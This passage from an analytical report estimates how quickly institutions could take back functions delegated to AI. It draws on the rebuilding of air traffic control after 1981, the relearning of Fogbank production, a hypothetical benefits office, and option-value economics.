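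An institution with too few people left to run a drill can list the steps of rebuilding and work out which ones depend on others. Restoration will take at least as long as the longest chain of dependent steps. The lender might buy software in four months but need longer to recruit and train underwriters over the same period, so getting the software a month sooner would not restore the service earlier.

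Training often determines the length of the chain because experienced people have to do the teaching. If *N* trainees are needed, *j* people can teach, each teaches *m* trainees at a time and a course lasts *c* months, then training everyone takes

*c* × *N* / (*jm*)

with *N* / (*jm*) rounded up to a whole number of groups. The 39-week estimate assumed that the lender could teach all 35 trainees at once. If only six of its 15 underwriters can teach, and each can take two trainees, it can teach 12 at a time. It would need three groups of nine months each, or 27 months. With two months to recruit the first group and three months of supervised work for the last, the lender would need 32 months.

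New underwriters could start teaching as soon as they finished the course. The lender would then have 18 teachers for the second group, enough for all 23 remaining trainees, and training would take 18 months instead of 27. But most of those trainees would learn from people who had only just learned the job.

Planners can also be too optimistic about steps that run in parallel. If a service needs five independent preparations and each has an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A plan that gives one date should therefore also give a later date that the institution is very likely to meet.

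### Rebuilding American air traffic control

In August 1981, about 11,400 of 17,272 US air traffic controllers went on strike, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*. President Reagan dismissed those who did not return within two days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to replace most of a highly trained workforce.

Service recovered much faster than the workforce. In the first weeks, the system could already handle 75–83% of earlier scheduled airline traffic. Supervisors and military controllers filled in, and the FAA restricted flights. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that the transportation secretary expected traffic to stay below its former level for as long as 21 months. The congressional auditor's *Aviation Safety* (GAO, 1986) reported that traffic at 74 major facilities in the first half of 1985 was more than 7% above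 its level in the same months of 1981. These figures don't show when traffic passed its old level, so it is unclear from them whether the secretary's forecast was right.

The number of fully qualified controllers, who can work every position in their area, recovered much more slowly. The table combines counts from GAO's 1986 report and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of number before the strike |
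|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,205 | 100% |
| After the dismissals | 3,400 (1986 report) or 5,000 (1991 report) | 26% or 38% |
| September 1985 | 8,315 | 63% |
| Fiscal year 1988 | 9,858 | 75% |
| Fiscal year 1989 | 10,232 | 77% |
| September 1990 | 10,824 | 82% |

Total headcount appeared to pass its pre-strike level only because the FAA changed whom it counted. It reported 17,226 controllers in September 1990, compared with 16,244 before the strike, but the 1990 total included 2,204 first-line supervisors, whom it had not counted in 1981. Without them the total was 15,022, about 8% below the old level. An institution that reports a restored workforce should use the same definition throughout and count qualified people separately from trainees.

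The pre-strike number may not be the right standard, because the FAA believed it had employed more controllers than it needed. It set a new goal of about 12,500 and reached it by September 1985, but a third of those controllers were still in training. The FAA also wanted fully qualified controllers to make up at least 75% of the workforce at every facility. Nine years after the strike, almost all facilities were still below that level, according to GAO. National figures also don't show how much facilities differed. In January 1991, 94% of controllers at Baltimore's radar approach facility were fully qualified, compared with 49% at Chicago's.

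Traffic volume alone would also have overstated the recovery. Controllers worked 908,000 hours of overtime in fiscal year 1985, up from 377,000 in 1980. In January 1982, while the FAA was still restricting flights, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, judged the system as safe as before the strike. After reviewing GAO's later findings, the foundation concluded that the system was no longer as safe. A recovery curve that required the pre-strike level of safety would show the service reaching that level and then falling below it as traffic grew.

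The time needed to train one controller would have been a poor estimate of the time needed to rebuild the workforce. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998) gives an average of about three years to qualify fully at the centres that control aircraft between airports. An estimate based on that average would have put recovery in late 1984 or 1985. But the FAA could not train all the replacements at once. The number entering training at these facilities rose from 701 in 1980 to 3,416 in 1982, while instructors and laboratory space were scarce. Some trainees learned from other trainees, and one controller who had been fully qualified for only eight months told GAO that he or she was already teaching a second student. In 1987, GAO still found facilities without enough qualified instructors, even with extra overtime.

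The FAA also lost about half of its recruits during training, when it had expected to lose 35%. It therefore had to recruit about 2,000 people, instead of 1,540, to produce 1,000 qualified controllers. The share of trainees who qualified fully at the centres later rose from 63–66% for the 1982–84 academy classes to 80–83% for the 1989–91 classes. Broach attributes this partly to instructors having more time for each trainee, although the FAA had also changed its selection and training.

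Rehiring dismissed controllers might have shortened the process. Some members of Congress proposed this in 1986, but GAO found that most controllers working at the time opposed it. An institution that plans to rely on former employees should consider how they left and whether their successors would accept them back.

Even the date of full recovery depends on the definition. An FAA official told Congress in 2008 that the workforce was fully staffed by 1992, according to Jetwhine (2026). Broach gives mid-1992 as the end of large-scale hiring but elsewhere describes the rebuilding as lasting until mid-1995. The later date better fits the count of qualified controllers. In 1990 the FAA had about 2,400 fewer of them than before and was adding about 500 a year, a rate that would have closed the gap around 1995.

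The FAA still had thousands of people who did the work every day and could teach it, but an institution that has delegated a function to AI for a decade might have far fewer.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in the W76, a US Navy nuclear warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s, and the plant that made it closed in the 1990s. In 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

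NNSA recognised the problem and allowed two years to relearn the process before full production. According to a 2009 GAO report, NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and finish the first refurbished warhead in September 2007. The plant opened about a year late, and the first warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008. The delay added $69 million in costs, including work on a substitute material.

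Finishing a warhead took about 30 months from the opening of the plant, as planned. NNSA's estimate of the relearning time was therefore roughly right, but its estimate for building the plant was too short. Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at the site for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare the equipment, and it disagreed with NNSA about safety rules. The construction schedule left no time for these problems, so a year's delay to the plant delayed the warhead by a year. The manager of the warhead programme also had no authority over construction. A plan to take back a function from AI should give one person authority over every step in the longest chain of dependent steps.

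NNSA also missed chances to learn earlier. The pilot plant could make small quantities of Fogbank, but NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other programmes after 2003 and restored it in 2004, when the new plant was already likely to be late. In the work that followed, NNSA found that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material. It had put off developing a substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

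According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA later said that it had solved the production problems and that the new material was at least as good as the original. GAO had recommended that schedules leave time for unexpected technical problems, but GAO later reported that NNSA had not done this for the W76 and that newer warhead programmes had the same weakness.

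## Combining the measurements into one result

A benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a week. Without the system, people would have to decide at least 6,000 a week, and the office can tolerate three months below that level. The office knows from drills, a staff count and training records how fast its people work and how soon more could join them. It now has to work out whether they could reach 6,000 claims a week within three months. All figures for this office are hypothetical.

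### The benefits office month by month

The office has kept 60 caseworkers, who can each decide 20 claims a week unaided. It can recall 100 former staff after a month, who would each decide 15 a week because they are out of practice. It can also start training 40 recruits a month, who need six months before they can decide 20 a week. Suppose the AI system fails without warning, and the office begins recalling and training people the same day.

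| Month | People deciding claims | Claims a week | Share of minimum service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 caseworkers | 1,200 | 20% |
| 1 | plus 100 former staff | 2,700 | 45% |
| 6 | plus 40 recruits | 3,500 | 58% |
| 7 | plus 80 recruits | 4,300 | 72% |
| 8 | plus 120 recruits | 5,100 | 85% |
| 9 | plus 160 recruits | 5,900 | 98% |
| 10 | plus 200 recruits | 6,700 | 112% |

The office reaches the minimum service in month ten, seven months too late. By then it has fallen about 115,000 decisions short of the minimum.

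The office would reach the minimum in month eight if training took four months, and in month thirteen if it took nine. With six-month training, it would restore the service in month fourteen if half the recruits dropped out, as happened when the FAA rebuilt its air traffic control workforce. Faster training can't solve the problem, because the office needs five groups of recruits and the fifth doesn't start until month four, which is already too late.

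To pass, the office needs more people who already know the work. With 225 practised caseworkers, it could decide 4,500 claims a week immediately and 6,000 after the former staff returned. That would leave two months to spare if the decision or the recall were slow. At an assumed €50,000 each, the extra 165 caseworkers would cost €8.25 million a year.

The office fails only if it loses the AI system suddenly. With a year's notice, it could train recruits while the system kept working, and its 60 caseworkers would be enough to start from. Even if training took nine months, the service would be below the minimum for only one month.

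### From single estimates to a probability

With 225 caseworkers, the office reaches exactly 6,000 claims a week. If one former employee declined to return, it would fall 15 claims short. A pass this narrow means little unless the office also knows how uncertain its estimates are.

Suppose the office's drills suggest a 50% chance that caseworkers would each decide 20 claims a week, a 25% chance of 18, and a 25% chance of 22. From its calls to former staff, the office judges that there is a 50% chance that all 100 would return, a 25% chance that 80 would, and a 25% chance that only 60 would. If the two inputs are independent, the office can multiply their probabilities for each of the nine combinations, then add up the results for the combinations that reach 6,000.

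At 18 claims each, the 225 caseworkers always fall short. At 20, the office passes only if all 100 former staff return, which adds 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 to the probability of passing. At 22, it passes if at least 80 return, which adds 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. The probability of restoring the service within the tolerance is therefore 44%, even though the office passes on its best estimates.

| Practised caseworkers kept | Extra cost a year | Probability of restoration within three months |
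|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 0% |
| 225 | €8.25 million | 44% |
| 250 | €9.5 million | 75% |
| 267 | €10.35 million | 94% |
| 284 | €11.2 million | 100% |

The last figure is 100% only because the ranges exclude anything worse than 18 claims and 60 returning staff, and wider ranges would lower it.

Real inputs can take any value, so an institution would normally use a computer simulation. The program draws a value for each input from its range, traces the restoration curve, and records whether the service reaches the minimum within the tolerance and stays there. After several thousand draws, the share in which it does is the probability of successful restoration.

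Several inputs may also turn out badly at the same time. A major change in benefit rules, for example, could slow the caseworkers and discourage former staff from returning. If the lowest outputs always coincided with the lowest numbers of returning staff, the probability with 267 caseworkers would fall from 94% to 75%. Drawing each input separately misses this effect, so an institution should look for causes that would affect several inputs together.

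The office as it stands, with 60 caseworkers, has zero probability of restoring the service within its three-month tolerance, but that figure does not show how late it would be. Suppose training takes six months with a probability of 50%, and four or nine months with a probability of 25% each, while the other ranges stay the same and recruits work at the caseworkers' pace. The office then has a 69% chance of restoring the service by month ten and a 97% chance by month thirteen. Training time has the largest effect on the date but does not affect whether the office meets its tolerance. Managers who looked only at the date might spend the whole budget on faster courses and still miss the tolerance.

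An average restoration time would be less useful than these probabilities, because a few very long delays can dominate it. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, studied how long American nuclear plants took to recover electricity from the grid. For losses caused by weather, the fitted distribution has a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 44.5 hours. Only about one loss in six would last longer than the mean, but the operators of a plant that can manage for 24 hours without the grid need to know that one in four would last more than a day.

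Their results also show how unstable a mean can be. An earlier update used data from 1988 to 2018, and the new one uses data from 1997 to 2023. Between the two, the mean recovery time for faults inside the plant rose from 4.5 to 18.6 hours, while the median rose only from 0.9 to 1.7 hours. They fitted that distribution to 16 events. Most institutions have never taken a function back from an AI system, so they have even less data and must rely on drills and judgement for their ranges.

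### How an average hides a shortage

A simpler approach is to score each part of the fallback and take the average. Suppose the benefits office scores 100 each for caseworker accuracy, equipment and written procedures, but 20 for staff, because it has only 60 of the 300 caseworkers it would need to decide 6,000 claims without help. The average is 80, but on the first day the office could deliver only 20% of the minimum service.

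The average is misleading because it lets a surplus in one part offset a shortage in another. However accurate the 60 caseworkers are, they could make up for the missing ones only if each decided 100 claims a week, five times their present output. Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem. Even if staff counted for half the total and the other three parts shared the rest, the office would score 60.

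### Gates and weights in the Santander protocol

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues use both averages and separate limits in their protocol for deciding whether to automate a role. The role must first have an expected net benefit of at least 15%. It then receives four risk scores between 0 and 1, each a weighted sum of three parts, and all four scores must be below 0.70.

| Risk | What raises the score | Weight in the overall score | Result at 0.70 or above |
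|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge erosion | Judgement that is hard to write down or slow to learn | 0.30 | Keep the human role |
| Resilience reduction | No manual backup, little tolerance for downtime, many dependent systems | 0.25 | Keep the human role |
| Regulatory exposure | Legal duties of human review, audits, high cost of reversal | 0.30 | AI does the work under human supervision |
| Loss of social and institutional trust | Customers who expect a person, a publicly visible role | 0.15 | AI assists and a person decides |

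A role that passes all four gates also receives an overall score, the weighted average of the four risks. If that score is 0.60 or above, the role needs human supervision. This limit is lower than 0.70 to catch roles with several moderate risks. A role that scored 0.65 on all four risks would pass each gate but fail the overall check.

The argument for separate gates is that some losses from automating a role are much harder to undo than a decision to keep the role. A bank can keep a role now and automate it next year, but it can't recover lost knowledge on demand. In one of the paper's examples, a role coaching managers scores 0.83 for loss of trust and fails that gate, but its other scores are so low that its weighted average would be only 0.25, and a bank using the average alone would have automated it.

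Rodríguez Arias and colleagues make the weights and limits adjustable because they regard setting them as a governance choice. No regulator ranks these risks in enough detail to fix the weights, and a hospital may reasonably care more than a bank about the consequences of each decision. The researchers acknowledge that a firm could adjust the settings until the protocol approved a decision it had already made to save money. To address this, they would have someone sign and date every change so that an auditor can compare it with the original settings. This helps only if the auditor can tell a good reason from a bad one, and the researchers have no results yet on which settings predict harm. They also haven't tested whether two analysts would enter the same values for the same role.

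The main weakness for measuring reversibility is that each gate's score is itself an average. The resilience score includes a yes-or-no field for whether a manual backup exists, but changing the answer from yes to no adds only 0.10 to the resilience score and 0.025 to the overall score. In one of the paper's examples, a loan-approval role with no manual backup scores about 0.61 and so passes the resilience gate.

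The benefits office would do even better. It could truthfully answer that a manual backup exists, since it has 60 caseworkers. It can also tolerate three months of downtime, far more than the 48 hours above which the protocol no longer treats downtime as a risk. These two answers give it the lowest possible score for recovery risk, although it would need ten months to restore the service. Recovery makes up 35% of the resilience score, so even with the worst values for the other two parts, the total would be only 0.65, too low to fail the resilience gate. The office might still fail another gate, for instance if the law required human review, but not because of its ten-month recovery time.

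The reversal-cost field has a similar limit. It is the cost of reintroducing human oversight divided by €500,000, capped at 1. A function that would cost €500,000 to take back therefore scores the same as the lender's loan decisions, which would cost €3 million. The cap may suit a single role, but it hides the difference in cost between one role and a whole service. Even at its maximum, the field adds only 0.2 to regulatory exposure and 0.06 to the overall score.

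To catch risks that build up across a process, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also calculate *automation density*:

*ρ* = time spent on automated steps / time spent on all steps

A process triggers a warning when its density *ρ* is at least 0.80 and the law does not require a person to take part in any step. In the paper's example, a loan process has five steps of equal length. If the bank automates all five, the density is 1.00 and the process triggers a warning. If the law requires a person to supervise the AI system in one of them, the density falls to 0.80, which still meets the threshold, but the legal requirement prevents the warning.

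They describe density as the share of a process that an organisation can no longer operate by hand, but density measures only how much the organisation has automated. The benefits office would have the same density with 60 caseworkers as with 284, although its probability of restoring the service in time would be 0% with 60 and 100% with 284. The exception for legally required supervision has the same problem, because one supervisor who approves the AI system's decisions may catch errors but can't decide 6,000 claims a week.

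The protocol's proposed forecasts could widen this gap. By default, they lower the resilience risk by 0.02 a year, partly on the assumption that AI systems will become more reliable. But greater reliability can weaken the manual fallback, so the benefits office's score could improve in the years that its caseworkers left.

These criticisms apply to a use the protocol wasn't built for. Its scores can help a bank decide which roles to examine before automating them. To find out whether people could take a role back, the bank should replace the yes-or-no backup field with the probability of restoration within the tolerance, and make that probability a separate gate.

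### Rating by the weakest part

Military readiness reports offer an alternative to averaging. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010), since replaced, covered four areas: personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition, and training. Each received a level from 1 (best) to 4. The unit's overall level was the worst of the four, so a fully staffed and equipped unit with level 4 training was a level 4 unit.

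Commanders could raise or lower the overall level if they explained why, but they couldn't alter the four measured levels, so a reader could always see where judgement had departed from measurement. A battalion commander could change the overall level by one step without approval and by two steps with a more senior officer's approval. Only Army headquarters could approve a change of three. A hospital could adopt the same rules for a manager who believes her department would cope better than it did in its drill.

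The U.S. Army also handled gaps in the evidence sensibly. When headquarters combined reports from several units, it counted any unmeasured area as level 4. For individual tasks, commanders were to base a "yes" on demonstrated performance whenever possible, and to report a "qualified yes" if they expected success but had not observed it. By that standard, the benefits office could give at most a qualified yes for its former staff until it had tested some of them.

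Moderate shortages multiply, so the office's total output can still be lower than the score of its weakest part. Suppose the benefits office needed 300 caseworkers and 240 turned up, or 80%. If each worked at 80% of the expected speed, the office would decide 3,840 claims a week, or 64% of the minimum. Both the average and the weakest score would be 80%. A rating by the weakest part is useful for choosing which shortage to fix first, but whether the office passes should depend on how many claims it could decide.

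### When several institutions need the same workers

Even if every benefits office passes separately, a government can't conclude that they could all take their work back at once, because they may be relying on the same former staff. Suppose two offices each keep 225 caseworkers, plan to recall the same 100 former staff, and pass on their best estimates. If both lost the AI system in the same week and split the former staff equally, each would decide 5,250 claims a week and fail. If one office received all 100, it would pass, but the other would decide only 4,500 and fail.

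Keeping more caseworkers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With 267 caseworkers each, each office has a 94% chance of passing on its own. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an 88% chance that both pass, but this assumes that each office has its own list of former staff.

With a shared list, the calculation has to start from how many former staff each office needs. To reach 6,000 claims, an office needs 80 of them if its caseworkers decide 18 claims each, 44 if they decide 20, and only nine if they decide 22. If caseworkers in both offices decide 20, the offices need 88 former staff in total and succeed only if all 100 return. Adding up every combination, with the same ranges as before and the two offices' speeds treated as independent, gives a 50% chance that both pass. Even that figure assumes the former staff are divided between the offices in the best possible way.

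Hospitals and nursing homes discovered a shortage of this kind during hurricanes. GAO reported in 2006 that administrators had contracts with transport companies to evacuate patients, but when several facilities in one community had to evacuate, they competed for the same vehicles and there weren't enough. Each contract may have looked adequate to an inspector who visited one facility at a time.

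Competition for benefits caseworkers is already visible in the United States, where states have been hiring to apply new work requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Montana planned to start applying the rules in July, but by early March 2026 it had filled 39 of the 59 posts it expected to need, according to KFF Health News' *States Face Another Challenge With Medicaid Work Rules*. The jobs require months of training. Missouri's social services agency had about 1,000 fewer front-line workers than a decade earlier and more than twice as many people enrolled in Medicaid and food assistance. Its director said the department had expected efficiency gains from upgrades to its eligibility software, many of which never came. No AI system had failed in either state, but a sudden return to manual decisions would increase demand for the same scarce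 workers.

A government can avoid counting people twice by keeping one list of the former staff, instructors and agency workers its offices rely on. It can then simulate every office losing the AI system at once, assigning each person to only one office in each run. It also needs to decide beforehand which offices get scarce workers first. Otherwise, offices may divide them in a way that leaves every office below its minimum.

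The number of offices that would lose the AI system at the same time depends on the cause. Johnson and Ma found that, at American nuclear sites with more than one reactor, both power losses caused by wider grid problems between 2009 and 2023 affected every reactor on the site, while none of the seven that began inside a plant did. Similarly, a corrupted local database might disable the AI system at one benefits office, while a fault in a shared model would disable it at all of them. The government therefore needs a separate joint result for each kind of event.

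### Using the result in a risk model

Nuclear engineers already combine restoration times with the frequency of failures. Johnson and Ma estimate that weather cuts off an operating American reactor from the grid about 0.0074 times a year. The probability that such an outage lasts more than 24 hours is 0.248. Multiplying the two gives about 0.0018 such events a year, or one in roughly 540 years of reactor operation. The plant's emergency generators should still supply its safety equipment, so a risk model also multiplies by the probability that the generators fail.

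A similar calculation works for a function delegated to AI. If scenario *j* occurs *λ*ⱼ times a year, and people would restore the function within its tolerance with probability *p*ⱼ, the expected number of failures to restore it in time is

the sum of *λ*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) over all the scenarios

Suppose the benefits office expects a sudden loss of its AI system once in 50 years and a withdrawal with a year's notice once in ten. With 60 caseworkers, the office would always fail after a sudden loss but would stay within its tolerance after a planned withdrawal in every combination of the ranges used above, so it would fail about once in 50 years. With 267 caseworkers, it would fail after only 6.25% of sudden losses, or about once in 800 years.

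The frequencies are much harder to estimate than the probabilities of restoration, because nobody has decades of records on how often regulators ban an AI system or every supplier fails at once. The office should therefore publish the two separately, so that someone who thinks a sudden loss is five times as likely as the office estimates can redo the calculation without repeating the drills. A weighted resilience score of, say, 0.61 can't be used this way because it isn't a probability, so multiplying it by a frequency gives a meaningless number.

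A model of catastrophic risk would need this probability for each essential function, such as payments, hospital care and electricity supply. These probabilities could help provide the scale for fallback capacity that Sienicki and Sienicki left open. For a fault that disabled many AI systems at once, the modeller would need the joint probability that people could restore all of these functions in time. With ten functions at 94% each, the joint probability would be about 54% if the recoveries were independent. It could be much lower if the recoveries required the same electricians, software engineers or emergency managers, or if one function could not restart until another was working.

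## Valuing the option to reverse a delegation

The benefits office could raise its chance of restoring the service in time from 0% to 94% by spending €10.35 million a year on extra caseworkers. Whether that is good value depends on how much being able to take the function back is worth. Environmental economists developed a method for valuing this kind of flexibility in the 1970s, when they were studying whether to build on wild land.

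### Developing land that nobody can restore

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a tract of wild land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Once she develops it, nobody can restore it. She knows what development would earn today, but not what the wild land will be worth in future, since someone might, for example, find a valuable plant there.

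An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain value with its average and approves developing land if the benefits exceed the costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this approves development too readily, because an owner who waits can act on what she learns, while an owner who has already developed the land can't. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, points out that the argument doesn't require the owner to dislike risk and applies even if she cares only about the average result.

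Henry (1974) reached the same conclusion in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* by studying a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who relied on averages would choose the irreversible option too often.

Michael Hanemann later gave the idea an exact form, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain. Let *θ* stand for the unknown facts about the future. Let *B*(0, *θ*) be the future benefit if the land is still wild and *B*(1, *θ*) the future benefit if it is developed. E means the average over all possible values of *θ*. An owner who leaves the land wild now, and learns *θ* before she chooses again, can expect a future benefit of E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}], because she will pick the better use in each case. If she learns nothing, she has to pick the use with the better average, which gives max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}.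 The *quasi-option value* is the difference:

QOV = E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}

The quasi-option value is never negative, because an owner can always ignore what she learns. Both terms assume that she leaves the land wild at first, so it is the value of information to someone who has waited.

Fisher and Hanemann calculated the quasi-option value for a partly hypothetical case in the mountains of Mexico, home to a perennial wild relative of maize that resists several diseases. They assumed expected future benefits of $3.1 billion from development and $0.8 billion from preservation, and the quasi-option value was still $328 million. The owner should therefore develop the land immediately only if this would bring at least $328 million more in current benefits than preserving it.

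### A delegation that cannot be reversed

The same reasoning applies to an institution deciding whether to delegate a function to an AI system this year or wait until next year. Suppose that, compared with having people do the work, delegation would save €10 million this year. Next year it would have a 70% chance of saving €60 million and a 30% chance of losing €100 million, with both amounts discounted to this year's values. By then the institution will know which case it is in. The rest of the example is in millions of euros.

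| Choice this year | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate irreversibly | 10 + 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | 22 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | 12 |
| Wait, and learn which case applies | 0.7 × 60 | 42 |

If the institution learns nothing by waiting, it will delegate next year anyway, because the average result is positive. If it learns that the system would lose money, it can avoid the loss by never delegating. Waiting is worth 12 without learning and 42 with it, so the quasi-option value is 30. Irreversible delegation is worth 22, less than waiting with learning, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have approved it because 22 is greater than zero.

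### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Business economists usually measure flexibility differently, following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. The book defines option value as the difference between what an investor gets when free to choose when to invest and what the same investor gets when the choice is now or never. In the example, an institution that can choose when to delegate gets 42 by waiting, and one that must decide now or never gets 22 by delegating, so the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 20.

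Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, took up the question of how the two measures are related, and in a later version concluded that they were equivalent. Other economists found an error in the argument. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. It uses a third quantity, the *simple option value* (SOV), which is the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. In the example, this is 12. If NPV is the net present value of delegating now compared with never delegating, *W* is the value of waiting with learning and *D* is the value of delegating now, then the Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) is

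DPOV = QOV + SOV − max(NPV, 0) − min(*W* − *D*, 0)

With the figures above, this is 30 + 12 − 22 − 0 = 20. The last term matters only when delegating now is better than waiting, in which case it keeps the option value at zero rather than negative.

Traeger also shows how to use each measure in a decision. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the institution should wait. An institution using the quasi-option value should delegate now only if the net present value exceeds QOV + SOV. Comparing the net present value with the quasi-option value alone can give the wrong answer. If delegation saved 25 this year instead of 10, its net present value would be 37, which is more than the quasi-option value of 30. But waiting would still be worth 42, so the institution should wait.

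### What a lower switching-back cost is worth

Unlike the owner of a forest, an institution can often undo a delegation if it pays enough. Let *K* be the switching-back cost in the bad case. If the institution delegates now and takes the function back when the system turns out badly, it can expect

10 + 0.7 × 60 − 0.3*K* = 52 − 0.3*K*

This holds for *K* up to 100. Above that, reversing the delegation would lose more than keeping the bad system, so the delegation is in effect irreversible.

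| Switching-back cost *K* | Value of delegating now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | Delegate |
| 20 | 46 | Delegate |
| 33.3 | 42 | Either |
| 80 | 28 | Wait |
| 100 or more | 22 | Wait |

By delegating now, the institution gains 10 from starting a year early but takes a 30% chance of losing *K*. Delegating now is therefore better when 10 is greater than 0.3*K*, or when *K* is below about 33. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes this kind of hurdle as a tax on acting early. For an irreversible decision, the hurdle equals the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would reverse course if she could, which here is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the institution can take the function back with a loss of 20, the hurdle falls to 6.

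Suppose the institution could retain enough trained staff and working procedures to cut *K* from 80 to 20. This would raise the value of delegating from 28 to 46, so the retained capacity is worth up to 18 if the institution will delegate in any case. If it is still free to wait, the capacity is worth only 4, because waiting already offers 42. At a price of 10, the institution should therefore buy the capacity only if it is committed to delegating. The price should include the whole cost of the capacity, since the institution pays its staff even if the system works well.

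Even with a smaller *K*, the decision is more complicated than a fully reversible one. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) considers a firm that can open and close a project repeatedly as prices change. If the firm recovers its whole investment on closing, it only has to compare today's revenue with today's cost of capital, and uncertainty about the future doesn't affect the decision. Davis and Cairns find that even slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with fully reversible ones. If *K* were zero, the institution could delegate whenever the system saved money this year, but with *K* at 20 it also needs to estimate the chance that the system will turn out badly.

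### What K has to include

*K* covers every component of the switching-back cost, including the losses that continue while people are taking over. An institution that leaves out those losses can reach the wrong decision. Suppose it would spend 15 on recruitment, training and software, and a bad system's losses of 100 would accrue evenly over the year. Each month of restoration then adds about 8.3 to *K*. If restoration takes two months, *K* is about 32 and delegating now is slightly better than waiting. If it takes three, *K* is 40 and waiting is better, but an institution that counted only the 15 would still delegate.

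The institution also needs to estimate *K* for the date when it would discover the problem, because the cost rises as experienced staff leave. If *K* is 20 on the day of delegation but 80 by the date of discovery, using 20 would overstate the value of delegating by 18.

The calculation also assumes that the institution will notice the bad case and act on it. Staff who no longer do the work may not recognise poor output, and managers who promised savings may be reluctant to admit that the system has failed. If the institution would take the function back in only half of the bad cases, and suffer the full loss of 100 in the others, delegation with *K* at 20 would be worth

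52 − 0.3 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 34

Waiting would then be better. Delegating would be better only if the institution noticed and acted in more than five out of six bad cases. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, includes a similar warning from earlier research on investment. A later choice counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to make it, has limited possible losses, and faces a meaningful decision about whether to use the option. A right to end a software contract fails this test if nobody can take over the work.

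### When an institution can learn only by delegating

Waiting was worth 42 only because the institution would learn next year whether the system was good, even if it waited to delegate. Fisher and Hanemann make the same assumption about wild land, and call it very important. Researchers can study a plant without destroying its habitat, so the owner learns as much by preserving the land as by developing it. An institution that waits can learn from others about a flaw in a widely used model or a change in the law, but it may have to use a system to discover how it handles the institution's own unusual cases.

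If the institution would learn nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 12. Delegating now is worth at least 22 at any value of *K*, so the institution will delegate, and the capacity that cuts *K* from 80 to 20 is worth the full 18. The objection therefore weakens the case for waiting but strengthens the case for paying to keep the delegation reversible.

If the institution has only a probability *w* of learning the answer by waiting, then waiting is worth 12 + 30*w*, which exceeds the 22 from irreversible delegation only if *w* is greater than one third. An institution that wants to justify waiting should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, and from whom. Other institutions may be waiting for the same information, in which case nobody will produce it.

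Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines the same problem for regulators. If regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, and Gans finds this case stronger when adoption is potentially reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about the risks over time, but find that gradual adoption is best. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. The results differ partly because the two papers make different assumptions about how people learn.

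### Trials and testing value

An institution can often learn by delegating only part of the work. Suppose it delegates a tenth this year, which saves 1, and that this is enough to reveal whether the system is good. In the good case, it delegates everything next year. In the bad case, it takes back the tenth at a cost of 0.1*K*. The trial is worth

1 + 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 0.1*K* = 43 − 0.03*K*

With *K* at 80, the trial is worth 40.6, compared with 28 for delegating everything. Even if the institution could never take back what it delegated, the trial would be worth 40, compared with 22 for full delegation. Full delegation is better only when *K* is below about 33, because the institution then loses more by postponing savings than it gains by limiting its exposure. The trial's advantage is probably larger than this, because people still do nine tenths of the work, so they keep their skills and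 could take back the rest for less than a tenth of the full cost.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* reaches a similar conclusion for firms. A pilot costs money, but it teaches a firm about its own organisation, which waiting does not, and leaves the firm free to abandon the system. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* also recommends small experiments over a pause in AI development, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

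However, a small trial may not reveal everything. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) assume that the chance of learning rises with the share of land developed. In the simplest version of their model, the chance is proportional to that share. They define the *testing value* as the extra value of being able to learn from development as well as from waiting.

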